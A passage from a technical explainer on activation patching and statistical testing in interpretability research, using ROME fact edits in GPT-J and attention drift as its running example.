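These two tests can give different results. Suppose the original model scores Paris 1.5 higher than New York, and the edit makes two heads add to New York's score. If each head adds 2, either is enough to cause the error. Copying one head's output into the original model produces the wrong answer, but restoring one head in the edited model doesn't correct it, because the other still adds more than 1.5. If each head adds only 1, the error needs both, so copying one head's output leaves the answer correct, while restoring one head fixes the error. A researcher who ran only one of the tests could wrongly conclude that a head plays no part.

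### Choosing what to swap

The broadest swap at a single token replaces the token's whole hidden state, which includes everything earlier layers have added to it. Narrower swaps replace the output of an MLP, an attention layer or a single head. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), for example, replaces a head's output just before the matrix $W_O$ and lets all other heads, tokens and MLPs run normally.

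A head's output combines attention weights with values, so swapping the output can't show which of the two matters. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a finer test that replaces queries, keys and values separately in a model trained on two copying tasks. On one task, giving the second layer the keys and values from a correct run restored normal accuracy. In an edited model, restoring only the subject's original keys should undo much of the drift and keep the new content, while restoring only its original values would remove the new content from the heads' output.

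The effect of a swap also depends on the token where it is made. Swapping activations at the last subject token affects the information that attention can carry from that position to every later token, while a swap at the last token of the prompt affects only the prediction.

Researchers often swap the activations of several adjacent layers at once. The residual stream is a sum, so one layer's contribution may be small, and its neighbours may carry the same information. Wang and colleagues used windows of six and ten layers. Wider windows give larger effects but make it harder to tell which layers are responsible.

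Testing each of GPT-J's 448 heads separately takes 448 runs per prompt. A cheaper method, attribution patching, estimates all the effects from a gradient:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

Here $M$ is the output score, $a$ is the component's current value and $\delta$ is the change that the swap would make. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with $\delta$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from the non-linear response of the network after the patched component, not from the component itself. They propose calculating a second-order term to identify and correct unreliable estimates. For a few important heads, running the actual swaps is simpler.

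### Choosing a measure of the effect

The output measure can be the probability of an answer, the share of prompts on which the preferred answer changes, or the difference between two answers' scores before the softmax. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

Counting how often a patch changes the model's answer can miss a large effect. Makelov and colleagues describe a patch that removed 46.7 per cent of the average score difference between two names but changed the preferred name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Several components often contribute to the same answer, and three components with effects of that size would together reverse it.

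Probabilities can mislead because the same change in score shifts them by different amounts depending on where they start. Adding 2 to an answer's log-odds raises a probability of 50 per cent to 88 per cent, but raises a probability of 1 per cent to only 7 per cent. Score differences are therefore better for comparing prompts or adding up effects.

A further step is to express the effect as a share of what the edit changed:

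$$\text{share restored} = \frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{edited}}}{Y_{\text{original}} - Y_{\text{edited}}}$$

where $Y$ is the chosen measure. The share is 0 if the swap does nothing and 1 if it returns the output to its original value. It becomes unstable when an edit barely changed the answer, because the denominator is then close to zero. Dividing the average change by the average damage avoids this problem.

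### Edited outputs in the original model

Wang and colleagues ran three patching experiments on GPT-J after ROME edits. In the first, they copied the outputs of the edited model's MLPs and attention layers into the original model, six layers and one token position at a time, and measured how far the right answer's probability fell.

On the distraction test, the edit itself lowered this probability by 5.26 percentage points. Copying MLP outputs lowered it by up to 4.59 points, and copying attention outputs by up to 3.74. The MLP effect was strongest near layer 5, which ROME had edited, and the attention effect at the last token, in the middle and upper layers.

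The two effects add up to 8.33 points, more than the total loss, so they overlap. This overlap is consistent with two stages of one process, in which the edited MLP changes the subject's state and attention later carries the change to the end of the prompt.

The loss of 5.26 points is larger than the 3.36-point loss in the paper's main results, where the right answer's average probability falls from 13.81 to 10.45 per cent. The tracing experiment may have used a different selection of prompts, so its figures are best compared with one another rather than with the main results.

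The attention result is weaker evidence for drift than it may seem. The subject's altered state can reach the last token only through attention, so some attention outputs had to carry the error even if no attention weights had changed. The experiment shows which layers carry it, but it copies changed weights and changed values together, so it can't separate their effects.

Wang and colleagues got similar maps with other window sizes and on the relation test. Copied outputs raised the wrong answer's probability in largely the same places where they lowered the right answer's. In the last few layers, however, copying edited outputs made the right answer more likely. They suggest that the swap disrupts a mechanism that normally keeps the model from being overconfident. If so, part of a patching effect can come from disturbing the network rather than from the information swapped in.

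### Original attention weights in the edited model

The second experiment tests drift more directly. Wang and colleagues ran the original model on each test prompt, stored its attention weights and used them to overwrite those of the edited model in ten consecutive layers, while the edited model kept its new values. Restoring the attention weights in middle and upper layers cut the wrong answer's probability by 54.0 per cent on one test and 89.6 per cent on the other, and raised the right answer's by 28.6 and 739.2 per cent.

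The sentence reporting these figures doesn't name the tests, but the larger changes must belong to the relation test. On the distraction test, a gain of 739 per cent would raise the average probability of the right answer from 10.45 to 88 per cent. The table below applies the reported changes to the averages in the paper's results tables:

| | Edited model | Reported change | Implied result | Unedited model |
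|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction test, right answer | 10.45% | +28.6% | 13.4% | 13.8% |
| Distraction test, wrong answer | 24.9% | −54.0% | 11.5% | not given |
| Relation test, right answer | 3.29% | +739.2% | 27.6% | 8.8% |
| Relation test, wrong answer | 48.4% | −89.6% | 5.0% | not given |

Three of the implied results are plausible, but the fourth would make the relation test's right answer three times as likely as in the unedited model. Restoring the original attention weights shouldn't make a damaged model that much better than it was before the damage. A 739 per cent gain would reach the unedited model's 8.8 per cent from a starting value of about 1.05 per cent, not 3.29. The experiment may have used a harder subset of prompts, or the paper may have averaged the relative gains of individual prompts, which a few very small starting values can inflate. The baseline to use with the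 739 per cent is the unpatched model, which Wang and colleagues plot at layer 0 of this experiment's chart. The fall in the wrong answer's probability is a better summary because it can't exceed 100 per cent.

The large fall on the relation test is good evidence that the error depends on attention. The original weights did more than block attention to the subject, which could by itself suppress New York by keeping out the new content. The model also needs information from the subject to give the right answer, such as the tower's colour. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the subject made right answers much less likely, but here the right answer became more likely.

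Restoring the weights doesn't completely fix the model's performance on the distraction test. The implied 11.5 per cent for the wrong answer is well above the 4.6 per cent that Zhang, Ye and colleagues measured in unedited GPT-J on a larger set of similar prompts. The comparison is rough. The remaining difference could come from the new content, drift outside the ten layers, or both.

Correcting the error this way also doesn't show that the drift came first. New content that reaches the last token through unchanged weights can cause drift in later layers, and the heads there may then bring in more of that content. Restoring those heads' weights would stop this amplification even though the new content started it. Restoring only the subject's keys would help show whether the drift or the new content came first, because the subject comes earlier in the prompt and nothing that happens at the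 last token can alter its keys.

### Restoring the weight on one token

In the third experiment, Wang and colleagues restored only one query–key score per head, between the last token of the prompt and one earlier token, again across ten layers. Restoring the score for the last subject token changed the probabilities nearly as much as restoring all the weights. This is the most direct evidence that the change in probabilities comes mainly from attention to the subject.

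However, they replaced this score before the softmax, which depends only on differences between scores, so the attention weight may not return to its original value. For example, a head that scores the subject 1 and the other three tokens 0 gives the subject a weight of 0.48. If an edit adds 2 to every score, the weights don't change. But restoring only the subject's score leaves it at 1 while the other tokens stay at 2, and the subject's weight drops to 0.11. This would suppress the new content in a head that hadn't drifted.

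An edit can shift a row of scores in this way if it changes the last token's query along a direction that all the keys share. Wang and colleagues don't report the attention weights after the swap. A safer version would restore the subject's original weight after the softmax and rescale the other weights so that the row still sums to 1.

### Separating attention from content

Restoring the original weights removes the change in attention, but also removes the extra effect of giving more attention to new content. In the notation used earlier, where $A$ and $A'$ are the old and new weights on the subject and $v$ and $v'$ its old and new values, the swap removes

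$$(A' - A)\,v' = (A' - A)\,v + (A' - A)(v' - v)$$

The last term depends equally on both changes, so if restoring the original attention weights removes the side effect, that doesn't show that the change in attention alone caused it. A full comparison tests all four combinations of original and edited attention weights with original and edited values.

Suppose the rest of the network favours Paris by 1.5, and an edit raises a head's weight on "Tower" from 0.1 to 0.5. The subject's value favoured Paris by 1 before the edit and favours New York by 5 afterwards. New York's lead over Paris is then:

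| | Old values | New values |
|---|---|---|
| **Old weights** | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| **New weights** | −2.0 | +1.0 |

The model gives the wrong answer only when both the attention weights and the values come from the edited model. Restoring either one corrects the answer, so a researcher who restored only the weights or only the values would blame that component alone. The first column shows that attention drift alone would have helped the model, because the original values supported Paris.

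The joint effect is the amount by which the four cells depart from simple addition:

$$1.0 - (-1.0) - (-2.0) + (-1.6) = 2.4$$

This equals the increase in weight, 0.4, multiplied by the change in the value's contribution, 6. The calculation works for score differences but not for probabilities, because the softmax would add another interaction.

Wang and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of old and new attention weights and values. The original model has old weights and old values, the edited model has new weights and new values, and the restored model has old weights and new values in the chosen layers. The remaining combination could be tested by putting the edited model's attention weights into the original model. If that caused many wrong answers, drift in the attention weights would be harmful by itself, whereas if it caused few, drift would be harmful mainly because it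 increases the influence of the new content.

To fill all four cells, a researcher would store both models' attention weights and value vectors on each prompt, then compute each head's output at the last token from the chosen combination. The swap should cover all the layers above the edit, because any layer left out keeps the version from the model being run, and the "old weights" cell then still contains some drift.

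### Swaps between training stages

Researchers also use activation patching to compare a model before and after ordinary training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied why language models often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text, even when their internal states contain the information. On average, post-training (the stages that turn a base model into an assistant) made their answers less sensitive to the difference.

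To find where this change arose, Laubrock studied two models with published checkpoints from each stage. Combining the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another pointed to weights in the early layers. Laubrock also exchanged internal states between checkpoints. From the middle of the network onwards, the states at the tokens after the text transferred the change, but those of the text itself did not. An edited fact shows a similar separation between the altered weights and the states that later carry their effect. The altered weight matrix is in layer 5, and the states are at the last token of the prompt in the middle and upper layers.

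*Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that the opposite swap, which puts the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model, reverses the fine-tuned behaviour.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared two training stages of the model Olmo-3 on addition problems by patching activations within and between them. Each stage supplied activations to itself and to the other, giving four combinations. The patched activations came from a problem with the opposite carry digit. Because moving activations between checkpoints may itself disturb a model, Dalton also patched in activations from the same problem and subtracted that effect.

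In Dalton's natural examples, the interaction between supplier and reader was close to zero (−0.025 nats for the digit in question, 95 per cent interval −0.084 to 0.030). This is weak evidence that the two stages use carries in the same way, because there were only 15 pairs of problems and, in a separate test of 64 controlled problems, the main patch never produced the complete answer that the new carry required. The same-problem control is more useful here. An equivalent check for an edited model would swap attention weights on prompts that don't mention the edited subject, where the swap should change almost nothing.

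When activations are swapped between training stages, the receiving layers may use a different internal format from the layers that produced the activations, because training can change every layer. ROME edits avoid this problem because the layers above the edit have identical weights in both models.

### States that neither model produces

Combining the original model's attention weights with the edited model's values creates a state that neither model produces by itself. The rest of the network may respond to this unusual combination rather than to the information in it.

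In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such mixtures can distort results. They studied circuits, small sets of components proposed to explain a behaviour. The standard test replaces the signals from everything outside the circuit and checks how closely the model's output stays the same. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automated methods had found on four language-model tasks. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the test gave the higher score to the circuit that was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

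The type of replacement made a large difference. On a task that compares years, with circuits made by altering a published one, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4 per cent of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4 per cent when they were zeros. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong rankings. Geng and colleagues had selected those 100 cases, so this shows that mixed states contribute to the problem but not how often they do.

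Wang and colleagues used values from a real run of the other model, which is safer than using zeros. Controls can also test whether the effect depends on which values are copied and into which heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses two such controls. One copies activations from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and the other swaps an equal number of randomly chosen heads. In an edited model, copying in the original model's attention weights for the test prompt should reduce the error more than copying weights from another prompt of the same length, and more than making the same swap in random heads. A significance test can then show whether the difference is larger than expected by chance.

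### Compensation by other components

Patching can also miss a component that matters. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and others (2023), who found backup components in language models. These are normally inactive but take over when a researcher disables another component. This self-repair can leave the output almost unchanged, so the disabled component appears unimportant.

The same could happen when a researcher restores the attention weights of one head in an edited model. The subject's state still contains New York, and a head in a later layer may copy it instead, so a result of zero for one head doesn't rule out that the head plays a role.

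Swapping a whole window of layers reduces this problem, because it also restores many of the heads that could take over. One can also restore a single head while holding all later heads at their outputs in the edited run, which measures the head's direct effect. Comparing this with the head's effect when later heads run normally shows how much the later heads compensate.

### Misleading results from single directions

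Some researchers patch only part of a component's activation, such as a single direction in a vector of several thousand numbers. This can identify a feature more precisely, but Makelov and colleagues showed that it can also produce the right output through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It computes three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, ignoring the first. Only the third number carries the signal, because the first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

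Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in the value for an input of 5, along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The hidden numbers change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third number would have produced the same output. Here, the difference in the first number changed the second, which never varies in normal use.

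Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in GPT-2 Small, where a small part of an MLP seemed to matter more than the whole MLP. Each prompt introduced two people, such as Mary and John, and stopped just before naming the person John gave something to, so the right answer was "Mary". The researchers searched for the direction in the MLP's neuron activations that would best switch the model to the other name. Patching this direction removed 46.7 per cent of the score difference between the names, but patching the entire MLP increased the difference by 8 per cent.

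To check for the illusion, they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's second matrix maps to zero, which can't affect the output. This reduced the patch's effect from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. For a direction in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent in the same check. (A value over 100 means that the model now favours the other name on average.) The residual-stream direction is therefore much more likely to be one the model uses.

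*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) shows why direction patching is still attractive. Copying 16 directions from a fine-tuned model into its base model at layer 18 recovered 91 to 94 per cent of the fine-tuned performance. A different set of coordinates, chosen for their clear geometric meaning, transferred almost none of the gain, raising accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent.

Wang and colleagues swapped complete outputs and attention weights, so this illusion doesn't affect their results. It does affect what we can infer from an edit about where a fact is stored. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction in an MLP is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of its weights. A ROME edit may therefore succeed by activating an unused route through the layer, whether or not the original fact was stored there.

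### Where tracing points and where edits work

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly. They used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers and compared the edit's success with the strength of the tracing effect at the same layer.

The tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default in the experiments, their correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

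These percentages partly reflect ROME's high success rate, which averaged above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last and left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues' conclusion also held for other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

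They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Tracing shows where the information passes during a run, but not where changing the weights would work best.

*Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) found that in small models trained entirely on invented facts, patching was a good guide to where to edit with ROME, but not with fine-tuning. Patching pointed to the first MLP at the subject tokens, and ROME worked best in the first layer. With fine-tuning, editing the last layers succeeded just as often as editing the first and did less damage to other facts.

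Similarly, restoring attention weights while the edited model runs can reduce its errors, but this doesn't establish that an editor should prevent attention drift when it calculates the model's new weights. Establishing that would require testing such an editor, because it might force the new answer in another way or fail to write the fact at all.

### Interactions between two components

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching components one at a time often can't test whether each effect would stay the same if another component changed, though a researcher using this method may assume it would.

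Imagine a head A that feeds a later head B. Call their outputs $a$ and $b$. Both start at 0, and B normally copies A, so $b = a$. One possible rule for the final score is $b$. Another is $b + a(b - a)$, which includes an interaction between the heads:

| Patch | $a$ | $b$ | Score under $b$ | Score under $b + a(b-a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only, set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B only, set to 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
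| Both | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The extra term is zero when only A changes, because B copies A, and when only B changes, because $a$ is still zero. Patching either head alone therefore can't distinguish the two rules, but patching both together does.

Kadu and colleagues calculated how much one-at-a-time patching misses when the heads have straight-line connections and the possible rules are polynomials up to degree three. It can't detect 30.0 per cent of the dimensions of that set of rules with two components, or 71.4 per cent with five. In 185 runs on trained networks (GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models), single patches never missed the interaction completely. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction was more than ten times as visible when they patched both components.

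To measure such an interaction, they compare four outputs:

$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are replacement outputs for heads A and B, and 0 means the head keeps its original output. $T$ is zero when the effects are additive. It is calculated the same way as in the four-cell comparison of attention weights and values.

They applied it to GPT-2 Small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by a median of only 2.62 per cent of its typical size, although the median of the largest deviation in each run was 17.4 per cent. Interactions were also small on average in a repeat on 24 new prompts, with criteria fixed in advance. The comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too small to distinguish clearly from numerical noise.

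These small interactions don't justify leaving a cell out when testing an edited model. Kadu and colleagues forced the later head to produce a chosen output, so they measured how the rest of GPT-2 combines two finished outputs. Inside a single head, though, attention weights and values multiply, so when an edit changes both, their effects on the head's output don't simply add up, except where the change in value doesn't affect the two answers.

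## Testing whether the result could be chance

A model gives the same attention weights, apart from rounding, each time it runs on the same prompt, so researchers can compare the original and edited models to see whether one edit changed one head without a statistical test. Chance affects the results through the choice of facts to edit. Wang and colleagues edited 1,683 facts, and a different 1,683 would have given somewhat different correlations between attention drift and wrong answers. Statistical tests estimate how large that difference could be.

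### What the correlation of 0.49 establishes

A test starts from a null hypothesis, here that edits with more drift don't tend to produce more error. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Wang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.00001 for the correlation of 0.49 on the distraction test, so chance in the choice of facts is a very poor explanation for that correlation.

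With this many facts, however, even a weak correlation passes that threshold. The test statistic for a correlation $r$ from $n$ facts is

$$t = r\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

If the calculation used all 1,683 facts, a correlation of only 0.11 would give $t \approx 4.5$ and a p-value below 0.00001, though it would account for about 1 per cent of the variation in error. The correlation of −0.15 between error and the cosine of the hidden states on the relation test would also be statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues treat it as weak.

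The size of the correlation is therefore more informative than its p-value. It is an effect size, and squaring it gives the 24 per cent of the variation in error mentioned earlier. A confidence interval adds how precisely the study measured it. If researchers repeated the study many times with new facts, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true correlation. The usual method first converts $r$ to a scale on which the error is nearly the same for every correlation:

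$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = 0.536, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}} = 0.0244$$

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range of 0.488 to 0.584, which converts back to a correlation between 0.45 and 0.53. The same calculation for the relation test's correlation of 0.62 gives 0.59 to 0.65.

Smaller samples give wider intervals. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.748 between drift and how hard a fact was to edit, based on 100 edits, and say only that p is below 0.05. The interval runs from 0.65 to 0.82, which is more useful than the p-value.

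These formulas work best for roughly bell-shaped data, but the probabilities of wrong answers may bunch near 0 and 1. A bootstrap does not assume that shape. The researcher draws 1,683 edits at random from the original 1,683, allowing repeats, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95 per cent of those correlations.

### Comparing two correlations

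Wang and colleagues also rank their correlations. On the distraction test, for example, they rank the largest change in any head's weight on the subject (correlation 0.55) above the same measure for the other tokens (0.49). They report p-values below 0.00001 for both, but these come from testing whether each correlation is zero, not whether one is larger than the other.

A direct comparison has to allow for the fact that both correlations come from the same edits. It needs a third number, the correlation between the two drift measures, which the paper doesn't report. Assuming 1,683 independent edits, the standard test for correlations that share a variable gives these p-values:

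| Correlation between the two drift measures | Subject against other tokens, distraction test (0.55, 0.49) | Largest change against sum, relation test (0.53, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | below 0.00001 | 0.02 |

The subject's stronger correlation with the error on the distraction test is probably real, since the two measures partly reflect the same change and should be positively correlated. On the relation test, the largest change correlates with the error more strongly than the sum does, but this difference is real only if those two measures correlate with each other above about 0.7. They may well, because the sum includes the largest change, but someone would have to calculate it. Even a reliable ranking of correlations wouldn't rank the causes by importance, because a noisy measure of an important cause can correlate less with the error than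 a precise measure of a minor one.

### How sure and how large

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, published a table that separates certainty from size unusually well. For 1,000 edits per row, they compared the probability the original model gave to the original fact with the probability the edited model gave to the new one:

| Model | Editor | Original model | Edited model | p-value | Cohen's d |
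|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 0.045 | 0.866 | $2.9 \times 10^{-165}$ | 3.78 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 0.046 | 0.614 | $3.5 \times 10^{-156}$ | 1.54 |
| Llama-3.2 | ROME | 0.000025 | 0.000196 | $1.6 \times 10^{-68}$ | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2 | MEMIT | 0.000025 | 0.000117 | $1.3 \times 10^{-73}$ | 0.35 |

Cohen's d is a difference in means divided by a standard deviation, which measures how much individual values vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. All four p-values rule out chance, but the effect of ROME is eleven times as large in GPT-2 XL as in Llama-3.2. In Llama-3.2, the average probability rose about eightfold but reached only 0.02 per cent. That is oddly low for a successful edit, perhaps partly because of how the answers were split into tokens.

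The paper doesn't name its test, but it was probably the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The p-value in the first row is close to the smallest that this test can give with 1,000 pairs, roughly $10^{-165}$, and a test on the means would have given only about $10^{-25}$ for the third row. The Wilcoxon test uses the direction of each change and the rank of its size, so once nearly every edit has raised the probability, larger increases can hardly lower the p-value any further.

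Holmov and colleagues present these numbers under the claim that edits cause excessive attention, but the numbers are output probabilities, not measurements of attention. Their evidence about attention comes from other experiments, including one that removes a shared set of edited weights. The null hypothesis was also never plausible, because ROME and MEMIT search for a vector that raises the probability of the new object.

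### A test for edited models

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, divide a hypothesis test into five parts. For the question of whether edits make a particular head attend more to the subject, they could look like this:

| Part of the test | Choice for attention drift |
|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | Average change in the head's weight on the subject |
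| Reference distribution | The same average after random changes of sign |
| Null hypothesis | Edits are as likely to lower the weight as to raise it |
| Test statistic | How often a random average is at least as large as the real one |
| Rule for rejection | Reject if this share is below 0.05, after correcting for the number of heads |

The unit of analysis should be the edit, not the prompt. Ten distraction prompts that follow the same edit share one target vector, and if that vector is extreme, all ten will probably show a lot of drift. Suppose a study makes 100 edits and tests each with $m = 10$ prompts whose results correlate at $\rho = 0.3$ within an edit. The 1,000 results then carry as much information as

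$$\frac{1000}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{1000}{3.7} \approx 270$$

independent ones. A test that counts all 1,000 understates the standard error by almost half. The simplest remedy is to average the prompts within each edit first.

It isn't clear whether Wang and colleagues averaged the results within each edit or counted every prompt separately. Their interval for unedited GPT-J on the distraction test extends 1.3 points either way. One yes-or-no result for each of 1,683 edits would give 2.3 points, so many edits probably had several distraction prompts. The interval is right if the researchers averaged, but too narrow if they counted prompts separately. The same uncertainty applies to the correlations.

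Researchers should also pair each edited run with the original model's run on the same prompt. Attention to the subject normally varies greatly between heads and between prompts. Subtracting the original model's attention weight from the edited model's removes this variation, which would otherwise hide a small but consistent change.

The permutation test then works on the paired changes. Suppose five edits change a head's weight on the subject by +0.10, +0.08, +0.05, +0.12 and −0.02, for a total of 0.33. Under the null hypothesis, each change could as easily have had the opposite sign, which gives 32 equally likely patterns. Two of them total at least 0.33 and two total −0.33 or less, so the p-value is 4/32, or 0.125. Five edits can't give a p-value below 2/32, however large the changes are. With hundreds of edits there are too many patterns to list, so the researcher draws a random sample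 of them.

To test the correlation between drift and error, the researcher shuffles the errors among the edits. Shuffling them only among edits of similar strength is a stricter test because it shows whether drift still correlates with error when the edits are about equally strong.

Testing all 448 of GPT-J's heads at the 0.05 level would flag about 22 even if none had a consistent change. Leaving out the heads at or below the edited layer, which can't drift, only reduces the number of tests to about 350. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/448 \approx 0.00011$ for all 448 heads. A permutation test with $B$ shuffles can't give a p-value below $1/(B+1)$, so it needs about 9,000 shuffles before any head could pass that threshold.

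The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It compares the $k$th smallest p-value with $0.05k/448$, so the twentieth smallest needs to be below only 0.0022. On average, no more than 5 per cent of the heads it selects should be false findings, though this guarantee depends on how the tests are related. Another option is to record only the largest standardised change in any head for each shuffle, and compare each head's real change with those maximums. If each shuffle flips the sign of an edit's changes in all heads at once, this method accounts for the tendency of heads to drift together. A thousand shuffles are usually enough.

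Choosing which layers to test can also bias a result. If Wang and colleagues used the same edits to choose their layers and to calculate the correlation, the correlation is probably a little too high. Using half of the edits to choose the layers and the other half to calculate the correlation would prevent this.

### Comparing with a randomised network

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, which tested many small brain regions without correcting for their number, found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result in BERT with random weights. Some parts of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at p below 0.05, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted whether a review was positive better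 than chance.

Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations but not the classifier's success. A random network still passes on information about which words a review contains, and that is enough to do better than guessing. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score for the real network and $T^{(b)}$ the score for copy $b$, the p-value is

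$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of copies. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

In a test with 1,000 reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised copies of the network. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies. A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, using copies that kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the later layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and the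 random layers reduced this to 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers clearly explained more. Comparing them only with random guessing would have attributed to them information that was already in the word vectors.

### Control edits

The comparison for an edited GPT-J should keep the trained network and change the property that distinguishes the edit. A GPT-J with randomised weights would be a poor comparison because it has no facts to edit and no attention heads that retrieve them.

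One control replaces the direction of the edit with a random one. In a ROME edit, the vector $\Lambda$ sets the direction in which the layer's output moves. The control keeps the lookup key $k_*$ and the length of $\Lambda$:

$$W_{\text{control}} = W + \|\Lambda\|\,u\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

where $u$ is a random vector of length 1. The MLP's output at the last subject token then moves exactly as far as in the real edit, but not towards New York. If the heads drift just as much, they are reacting to any disturbance of that size. These controls are cheap because they need no search for a target vector, so a researcher can make 20 or more for each fact and use the formula above.

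A random direction may be too weak a control, though. In GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to any direction a given head uses, so many heads may hardly respond to it. A stricter control would use $\Lambda$ from an edit of a different subject, rescaled to the right length. That vector comes from the same kind of search, but its content is wrong for the tower.

Another control uses ROME to re-edit a true fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, that the model already predicts. The edit still pushes the probability of "Paris" towards 100 per cent, but adds nothing false. If the edited model then gives "Paris" as the tower's colour and attends too much to the tower, the cause is the way ROME writes facts, not a conflict between the old fact and a new one. The shift will probably be shorter than for a false fact, so the comparison should again use edits of equal length.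 Wang and colleagues needed 7.8 seconds per ROME edit on one A100 processor, so re-editing all 1,683 facts would take less than four hours.

They report neither control. Their correlations therefore show that drift varies with error among real edits, but they don't show how much drift would result from an edit of the same size that didn't insert the new fact.

### Tests for circuits

The choice of comparison also matters for claims about which components carry out a task. Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits, including two that other researchers had built into a network by hand. In their strictest tests, they checked whether the circuit alone beats the full model about as often as it loses to it, whether the network without the circuit produces scores that have no statistical relation to the full model's, and whether every connection in the circuit matters more than connections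 added at random.

The two built-in circuits passed all three tests. Of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, the one for continuing repeated text passed two tests, and the one for completing programming documentation passed one. The other two, the GPT-2 Small circuits for naming the right person and for comparing years, passed none. About half of the connections in the year-comparison circuit could be removed without making it reproduce the model's behavior less accurately.

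In these strict tests, a circuit passes when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis. (The caption of the results table states this backwards.) A small sample makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass. Similarly, a study with few edits that finds no significant drift may have been unable to detect any.

Their more flexible tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from the rest of the network. But when the random connections could come from anywhere in the model, including the circuit, the documentation circuit no longer stood out. When a patching experiment on an edited model uses random heads as a control, the researcher should likewise say where they came from. Restoring heads from layers below the edit changes nothing,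 so using them as the control would make the suspected heads look important for a trivial reason.

A set of components can outperform a random set and still change from sample to sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 Small and two Llama-3.2 models. In GPT-2 Small, they calculated the exact effect of patching each connection on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half of the mean effect. When they used attribution patching instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

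They then searched for circuits in 100 bootstrap samples of the data and measured the overlap between each pair, as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The average overlap was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct prompts, which may partly explain the lower overlap. In one task, changing how they averaged the scores and what they patched in reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.09.

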